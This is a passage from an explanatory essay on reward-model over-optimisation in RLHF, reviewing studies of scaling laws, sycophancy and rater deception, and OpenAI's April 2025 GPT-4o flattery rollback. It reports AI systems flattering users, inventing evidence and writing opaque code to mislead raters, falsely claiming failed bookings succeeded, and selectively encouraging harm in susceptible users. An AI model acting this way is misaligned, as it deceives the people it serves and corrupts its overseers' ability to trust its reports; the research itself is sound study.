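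This is a small but real version of the molecular smiley. The reward model gave high scores to a kind of text that nobody had labelled because nobody had ever written it. However, the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, so the reward model's standard for a good summary had been distorted rather than replaced by an unrelated one.

Stiennon and colleagues also optimised summaries for ROUGE, a hand-written formula that scores a summary by its overlap with one written by a person. Quality stopped improving sooner than it did with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

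### The shape of the rise and fall

Plotting this rise and fall properly takes far more human judgments than researchers can easily pay for, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a model. The paper took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They could then optimise against a small model and use the gold model to check, at almost no cost, whether the answers were really improving.

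They optimised with ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly without a penalty for drift, and with best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. The drift from best-of-n is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a drift of about 6, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10.

Gao and colleagues measured distance, d, as the square root of the drift, and found that two simple formulas described the gain in gold reward. Each has two constants. The first, a, is roughly how much real improvement each step brings at the start, and the second, b, is how quickly that improvement wears off. (The constants take different values for the two methods.) A little calculus gives the peak of each curve and the point where all the gain has gone:

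| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is zero again | 2 times the peak distance | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

As an invented example for best-of-n, let a be 1 and b be 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would lose a third of that gain, and choosing from about 24 million would lose all of it, so best-of-n is fairly safe in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each training step starts from where the last one ended.

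Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000. They admit that the formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Independent bell-curve errors would only slow the rise, so they can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to cases unlike the reward model's training examples. If longer answers were always better in those examples, for instance, the reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it long after extra length has stopped helping. In related experiments, they had seen models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. This is the same mistake as in Yudkowsky's tank story, except that the false lesson holds for a while before it fails.

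When Gao and colleagues switched the penalty for drift back on, it did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance. It only had the effect of stopping training sooner. They warn that this may depend on their settings, but it suggests that the penalty protects people by limiting how far a model drifts, not by improving the direction it takes. They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one did not over-optimise more, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but they tested only two sizes and expected neither model to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

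Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers direct preference optimisation and similar methods. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

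### What more comparisons and larger reward models buy

Defenders of RLHF say that a model fitted to very many comparisons avoids the failure of a machine that has seen three smiles and four frowns. Measurements from these experiments partly support that claim.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than guessing when fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times didn't help. InstructGPT used rankings on about 33,000 prompts, well above the threshold.

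Larger reward models also helped. As their size grew, the constant b fell smoothly, while the constant a barely changed in the reinforcement learning runs. With best-of-n, halving b without changing a doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Developers can therefore optimise further against a better reward model before quality falls, but quality still peaked at every size that Gao and colleagues tried.

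The returns diminish quickly, though. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons made a reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8 points. If the first trend continued, five more points of accuracy would take about 23 times the data, or about 1.5 million comparisons. The trend can't continue for long, because raters disagree, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the data, was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

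The newest measurements show the same pattern on a larger scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they found the peak, the most real improvement possible from using it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to a prompt it had not been trained on. The peak rose linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

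That is very slow growth. By their formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million would add slightly less than going from 600 to 300,000 did. The formula explained about 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted that model almost equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. The curve also kept its shape when Aouad and colleagues gave one set of reward models noisy labels, drawn at random from Bradley and Terry's formula, about a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference.

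They also explain the result by supposing that every possible answer has a quality drawn at random from a bell curve. A developer with M comparisons can learn about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws is only slightly better than the best of M. This assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair. That is far too pessimistic, because real reward models do generalise to new prompts, so it is surprising that the measured curve has the predicted shape. The safe amount of drift also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer with ten times the data should allow only a little more optimisation.

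Aouad and colleagues only selected and reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual training for future work.

### What reward models score highest

A reward model gives a score to any text, so researchers can search for the text it scores highest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for answers one token long. They took ten open reward models that ranked high on a public benchmark, asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and included fragments of code, emoji and pieces of words in many languages.

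One model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "love", with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. Another model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first, then "LOVE" and "LIFE", with broken code mostly at the bottom. If reward models tracked human concepts as loosely as Yudkowsky expected, nonsense should have scored highest somewhere in such a search. Critics of *Magical Categories* can fairly count these results in their favour, since no rater had been asked to compare "felicity" with a fragment of code.

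The rankings also put words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals" and "blacks", near the very bottom, beside words for atrocities or lines of code. Christian and colleagues think the likely reason is that such words appear mostly in answers that raters rejected as unsafe, so the reward models learned to treat the words themselves as bad. If so, this is the closest match to the tank story in these experiments, because each label may have been reasonable even though the models learned something false from them.

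They also compared the reward models with about 12,500 people who had used a website to make 1.8 million choices between things with Wikipedia pages. A reward model put a randomly chosen pair of items in the same order as the people did roughly 65% of the time, though for two reward models the figure was about 78%. People ranked the universe first, while the reward models put it around 320th on average. Five of the ten reward models put "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The website's users were not a representative sample of humanity, and they saw pictures, so some of the gap is not due to flaws in the reward models. It is harder to excuse the gap for "Black people", which ranked about 200th for the users and about 6,600th for the models.

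Most of the reward models also gave higher scores to common words. For some models and questions, the effect remained after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word is. It probably comes from the pretrained language models that the reward models were built on, which learned to give common words higher probability. It might help explain why chatbots sound generic.

Longer answers are too numerous to check one by one, so Christian and colleagues used a program that keeps swapping tokens to raise the score. It started from a sensible reply, that there is no objectively best thing and everyone has their own preferences, and turned it into a string beginning "Perception disqualified no universal best thing ever". When the question was about the worst thing ever, another search produced a string ending "This famous response WINS!" These strings are friendly in tone and about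 the question, but they are not good answers. The search had no penalty for unlikely text, so the strings show what a reward model would score highly, and a chatbot trained with a reasonable penalty would be very unlikely to write them.

Two of these results together suggest that the failure gets worse as answers get longer. There are few enough one-token answers for the model's general knowledge of words to cover them, and the highest-scoring ones make sense. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, and in longer answers the search finds odd strings that neither pretraining nor the raters' choices had covered.

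### The same comparisons on different foundations

A reward model gets its inductive bias largely from the language model it starts as, and in 2026 researchers measured how much that matters.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models that developers had built on Meta's Llama models with others built on Google's Gemma. They used psychologists' lists of words for "agency", such as success and skill, and "communion", such as love and friendship. Across 54 versions of the question about the best or worst thing ever, Llama-based reward models leaned towards agency and Gemma-based ones towards communion. The Gemma group's ten highest-scoring tokens included on average five communion words and no agency words. The Llama group's included between three and four communion words and two or three agency words.

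The difference remained between reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same procedure. It was also present in the underlying language models before preference training. Christian and colleagues then built their own reward models from both language models, varying the source and amount of preference data, and called the effect "surprisingly durable".

This confirms Yudkowsky's logical point, since identical labels produced two different ideas of what is good. But they were love and freedom, which plenty of people would defend. On this evidence, the range of concepts a pretrained network might learn from people's choices is much narrower than the counting argument allowed. A developer who wants a particular balance of values still can't assume that the raters' choices will produce it.

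All of this work used open reward models. Outsiders can't run the same searches on the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

### Whether the recogniser or the raters failed

In the experiments with the strongest optimisation, the reward model failed while human judgment remained reliable. When Stiennon and colleagues showed raters the over-optimised summaries, the raters disliked them, so the reward model had misjudged what they would choose. In studies with a gold model, the error lies in the copy by construction, because the gold model's preferences count as correct. The wrong-category objection therefore describes a real failure. It occurs well outside the range of the training examples, takes more optimisation to appear when the reward model is larger or has more data, and has so far produced text that almost anyone can see is bad.

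Stiennon and colleagues' reward model exaggerated a human bias against shorter summaries. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits. Other people preferred the improved version 84% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time when the edits made it shorter. The reward model preferred these shorter improved versions only 63% of the time.

Gao and colleagues said that their method does not cover the other possible failure, where raters choose what only seems to match what they want. An earlier OpenAI project on summarising had already had this problem. Its model mostly copied sentences out of the text, which the raters liked, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues later dealt with this mismatch by giving raters detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their choices throughout. By the end,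 raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This was possible because a researcher can read a Reddit post and its summaries in a minute and judge for themselves which is better.

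## Experiments on flattery and on misleading the people who rate answers

The profane summary of the gymnastics post appeared because a reward model had misjudged what raters liked. Training on approval can also go wrong when the reward model correctly predicts what raters will like but they misjudge the answer. An early example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought learning from human comparisons to modern neural networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. Raters took three to five seconds per pair and kept judging new clips while the program trained, so the reward model went on learning.

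A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The same method failed with a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand placed itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A video from one angle gives little sense of depth, so even careful raters could make this mistake. This is a simple case of the problem Lang and colleagues later analysed, in which raters see only part of what happened.

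Two features of the method guard against other errors but did little to help here. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept a program from exploiting flaws in the reward model, but the people making the new comparisons saw the same misleading picture. The reward model also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answered at random, but these raters were all likely to make the same mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

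OpenAI reported this as an anecdote, without saying how often the illusion worked or how many raters it fooled. Raters preferred a movement that happened to look like a grasp, and training made that movement more common, so the illusion could arise without any plan to deceive.

### Whether raters prefer agreeable falsehoods

A chatbot can win comparisons by agreeing with people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots commented more favourably on an argument when the user claimed to like it and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user answered with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop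 in Llama 2. The chatbots also often went along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked.

Developers had used human feedback to train all five chatbots, so these tests had no comparison group and couldn't show that the feedback caused the flattery. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the feedback. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model given only these features predicted 71.3% of the human choices held back for testing, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

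Other things being equal, an answer that matched the user's views was more likely to win, and this was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points. If agreement raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, it raises the reward by 0.24 under Bradley and Terry's formula. If the starting model agrees with the user half the time, the ideal trained model then agrees 62% of the time with β at 0.5 and 92% of the time with β at 0.1. So raters who slightly prefer agreement can produce a model that nearly always agrees, if the training is strong and nothing else in the answers outweighs that preference.

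The main experiment tested whether people and reward models prefer true answers to persuasive false ones. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The possible replies were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing answer that agreed with the user.

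The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a falsehood that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers without internet access then judged each pair of an explained correction and a falsehood. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

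This is close to the test that distinguishes a bad reward model from bad raters, which is to show the same pairs to new people. On the comparisons that both judged, the reward model and the people erred in the same direction on the same kind of question. That suggests that the fault lay at least partly in human judgment, and that more comparisons from the same kind of rater would not remove it. The people never compared the falsehoods with the bare corrections, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred the falsehoods 95% of the time, as the reward model did. They might have, since a bare correction is a poor reply even when it is true.

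Sharma and colleagues made the raters' task harder by generating 4,096 falsehoods for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, so raters faced much more persuasive flattery than an ordinary chatbot would produce. But the raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and someone who does may find it harder to prefer the correction.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced two kinds of flattery, agreeing with suggested answers and repeating the user's mistake about the poet. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat the user's mistake and to give slanted comments on the user's text. The reward model was trained on AI judgments of harmlessness as well as human judgments of helpfulness, so it did not measure human approval alone.

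Sharma and colleagues also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model without retraining it. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Choosing answers with this version consistently produced less flattery. The reward model could evidently recognise answers more truthful than those it normally rewarded. This supports Barnett's view that these networks learn a good deal about what people value, but it also supports Yudkowsky's, because that knowledge had no effect until the researchers added the request for truthful answers.

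### How much flattery comes from pretraining

Flattery was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or the demonstrations must have contributed. Researchers have disagreed about how much. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2022 experiment which found that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A 2023 rerun on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no such agreement. More recent work has traced the tendency to pretraining, instruction training and preference training.

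Yao and colleagues argue that these studies measured different things. They tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, taken at stages of training from the pretrained model to the released one. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the model's lead, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable it made its own answer than the suggested one, and how much of this lead the suggestion removed.

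Suppose a model's correct answer has a log-odds lead of 3 over the wrong one, which makes it about 20 times as probable. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 doesn't change the model's answer, because the correct one is still nearly three times as probable. The same suggestion makes a model with a lead of 1.5 switch. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more independent, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Training after pretraining increased the typical lead by a factor of two to twenty, so released models could look less sycophantic merely because they were more confident in all their answers, including wrong ones.

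Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who usually gets such things wrong. Each family's released model kept its pretrained model's ranking of these suggestions in 196 of 200 checks. Part of the effect had little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no claim about which answer is correct, yet it had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Giving weight to a knowledgeable person's claim is also often sensible, and anyone who read most human writing would learn to do it.

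The results were quite different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, and they almost never gave in on the fifth of questions where they were surest. The released models abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their surest ones. If the user named a wrong alternative, the models that had been through further training switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

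Results from different stages of training don't support the simple claim that human approval causes models to give in. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most readily when it had only learned to imitate example answers, and training on preferences made it firmer. In the OLMo 2 family, giving in became more common at every stage, including training on preferences. Examples of polite assistants can therefore teach a model to back down, and preference training can strengthen or weaken the habit depending on the data. The experiment did not separate human preferences from those generated by AI models.

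Most of these models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they answered with a single letter in two-turn conversations. Yao and colleagues had to leave the pretrained OLMo 2 out of the conversational test because it stopped answering with a letter. Models that reason at length before replying may behave differently.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't examine how people perceive the answers. A user may take a chatbot's apology as good manners or as evidence of an error, and counting changed answers cannot show which. The objection is fair, but it matters less when the chatbot has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

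### Wrong answers that raters accept

Raters can also approve a wrong answer that contains no flattery, because they lack the time or skill to find the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes this more common. Their tasks had known right answers, so they could measure separately whether an answer was correct, whether a person judged it correct, and how highly the training signal scored it.

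In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answer. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a hard problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, people earned more money for correct judgments. Each person saw a question only once and did not know whether the answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

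Wen and colleagues trained the passage model in two ways, using a reward model fitted either to people's judgments of similar arguments or to visitors' choices between two chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the students' judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one student's judgments and another's. Actual correctness correlated with the students' judgments at only 0.49, so a model could get better ratings from the students by passing easy tests than by writing correct programs.

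The most important measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people judge to be correct. General approval can rise because a model is right more often, but this rate counts only wrong answers. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that neither version was tested on questions where mistakes were easier for people to miss.

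| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| passages, reward model from judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| passages, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programs, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

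Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Out of 100 wrong answers about a passage, people accepted 41 before training and 65 after it. They had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more generous, they would have accepted more of the right answers too, and their overall error rate would have stayed much the same, because about half of the answers were right. In the first row, they did worse than chance.

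The trained passage model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

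### The dispute over the misleading models

A partial rerun of this experiment cast doubt on what had looked like the best evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to fool their raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the passage. A model that can't find the right answer, scored by a judge that can't check it, can improve only by becoming more persuasive. In the reruns, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time and invent reasons for it.

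Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50% during training. This time it rose from 49% to 72%, because the model could now find the correct answers and gained reward by giving them.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not show any of the new answers to people. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. This undercuts their claim that the missing text accounts for the whole original effect, because the change of model or the reasoning must have removed some of it.

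The programming result holds up better against the critique. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might by itself encourage dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

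Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that many companies cut long texts to save computing power. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents either. This reasonably describes some real situations, but their paper didn't mention the choice and described the training as standard. The raters in the study also had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

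The experiment still shows that real people accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a signal that can't detect the errors. It doesn't show how often normal training produces such a model. That seems to depend on how much a model can gain by being right. If the model can learn the task and the reward tracks correctness reasonably well, honesty may be the easier way to get a high reward. The risk should be greatest for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where raters are also least able to help.

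### Simulated users and the susceptible few

Carroll, one of the critics, had few doubts about the general danger. He had already helped lead experiments in which models learned to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users, rather than on the judgments of hired raters. Other language models played the users.

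The chatbot was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training and started out behaving well in nearly all the conversations. Williams and colleagues repeatedly let it talk to the simulated users, collected the most positive and most negative ratings, and trained on them. There were four kinds of conversation:

- Users talked about problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them.
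- Users asked the chatbot to book something, the booking tool failed, and they could not see the failure.
- Users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and the simulation gave them a pleasant experience if they did it.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and approved of agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training continued. The chatbot encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and endorsed extreme political views. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

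They then made the counselling conversations more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement, while the others approved of good advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. Clues in the conversation about what each user was like let it give harmful replies only to susceptible users, which earned more reward from them without losing any from the other 98%. The chatbot learned to do this even when the background information didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

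Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. The manipulative models often scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and in the 2% experiment there was no difference.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material, barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores, which could falsely reassure a developer. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases. This filtering stopped the booking chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

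The conversations about harmful choices come closest to the error that Hibbard admitted in 2012. In them, the chatbot earned its reward by changing what a person did, and the person, enjoying the result, rated it more highly. Unlike flattery, this behaviour put the user in a new situation where approval was easier to get. Williams and colleagues expected this behaviour to get worse when training rewards effects over longer conversations. They tried up to ten steps, but the training became too unstable to show an increase.

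A simulation can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them, or whether they would reveal their susceptibility as clearly as the simulated users did. Williams and colleagues wrote those reactions into the instructions for the models that played the users, and they call the pleasant experiences after harmful choices unrealistic. The experiment tested what training does if some users react this way. It also used user ratings as the main training signal, without most of the other signals that developers now combine. Evidence on these points has to come from the published record of chatbots used by the public. Williams and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a very small susceptible minority is enough for training to produce the harmful behavior. This is plausible, but their own evidence covers only the shares they simulated.

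Hired raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can learn only what works on raters in general. This protection fails when raters hold the conversations themselves, as some of Anthropic's early raters did, because what they type reveals something about them.

In 2024, Denison and colleagues tested whether flattery grows into something worse. According to Williams and colleagues, the experiment found that models progressed from flattery to tampering with their own reward only very rarely, and after a specially designed series of training tasks. Williams and colleagues trained their own models on one kind of conversation, and the models often behaved harmfully in others. Learned manipulation can therefore spread, though that is still some way from a system taking control of its reward signal.

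### Disregard for truth, and ratings given in hindsight

A model trained on approval might become indifferent to whether what it writes is true, without aiming to mislead. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called statements made with this indifference bullshit. He distinguished them from lies because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It introduces an index of a model's indifference to truth and distinguishes four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

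The tests included 2,400 scenarios with 100 different AI assistants, as well as sets of questions about shopping and politics. Training with RLHF made the disregard for truth significantly worse. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The second result suggests that more reasoning won't necessarily correct what a model learns from human approval, although step-by-step reasoning was among the changes in the rerun where accuracy rose to 72%. The results may differ because reasoning can reach the answer in some tasks but not in others.

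Paltering is particularly hard for a rater to punish because checking each sentence would turn up nothing false. The harm appears only later, when the person acts on the answer. Someone who asks whether a hotel is convenient for a conference may be happy with a warm, confident yes, but would be much less happy after an hour on a bus. *RLHS* (2025) therefore proposes collecting ratings in hindsight, so that the evaluator sees a simulated account of what happened next before rating the answer, and training uses that rating.

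This produced more useful advice than RLHF based on immediate ratings, both in simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people, and users remained highly satisfied. Like the white lines around the robot hand, the remedy improves what the rater can see and leaves the rest of RLHF alone. It depends on the simulated consequences being roughly right, and the paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold over many stages.

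Rating answers in hindsight also brings back Hibbard's problem of who should judge. His 2015 book relied on the values people held before the machine acted, while hindsight ratings rely on their judgment afterwards. This is clearly an improvement in the hotel example, since a bus ride doesn't change what anyone wants from a hotel. But the simulated users who took up a harmful habit and enjoyed it were also rating the chatbot in hindsight, and those ratings trained it to give bad advice.

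## What happened in chatbots used by the public

Williams and colleagues had to simulate the users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings trained their chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar reward, based on ratings from real users, to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the new version flattered people.

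### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the episode in a short notice on 29 April 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and combined them in a single model. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that were correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and liked by users. OpenAI chose how much weight to give each of these rewards.

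The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, memories of earlier conversations and recent data, and each change had looked like an improvement on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this reward often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

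A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can turn a mostly frank model into a mostly flattering one. OpenAI gave no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal counts for 30% of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.25. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, Lambert's formula predicts that the ideal trained model gives the frank answer 92% of the time in the first case and the flattering answer 92% of the time in the second.

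Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their use of the product. The users seemed to like it, but some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. According to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no test for flattery that a model had to pass before launch. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

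The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem. It measured the model's success partly by the same kind of click that the update had trained the model to get, so more flattery and better answers would both have looked like success.

Once everyone had the new version, users complained that it was obsequious. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful statements. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about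 24 hours.

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests had shown and when it reversed the update, but its explanation of the cause is much more tentative. On 29 April it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. By 2 May it was calling its view an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general. It did not report the experiment that would settle the matter, training the same update without the thumbs reward and measuring how much the result flatters. Later retellings are less cautious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes the weakening of the other signals to the thumbs reward, whereas OpenAI had blamed the changes together.

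If the thumb ratings did contribute, the problem was mostly what people liked, since real users tried the new version and sincerely approved of it. But the correction also came partly from users, who complained over the weekend. People who clicked a thumb were judging one answer, while those who complained had had several conversations and seen what the chatbot told others, so they were judging how it behaved. Defenders of human feedback can fairly point out that the complaints were right.

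### Llama 4 and a ranking by votes

Developers can also tune a model to please strangers who vote on its answers, for example on the website LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena. Visitors don't know which models wrote the answers, and the site ranks the models by applying Bradley and Terry's formula to the votes. Visitors' choices on the site also trained one of Wen and colleagues' reward models.

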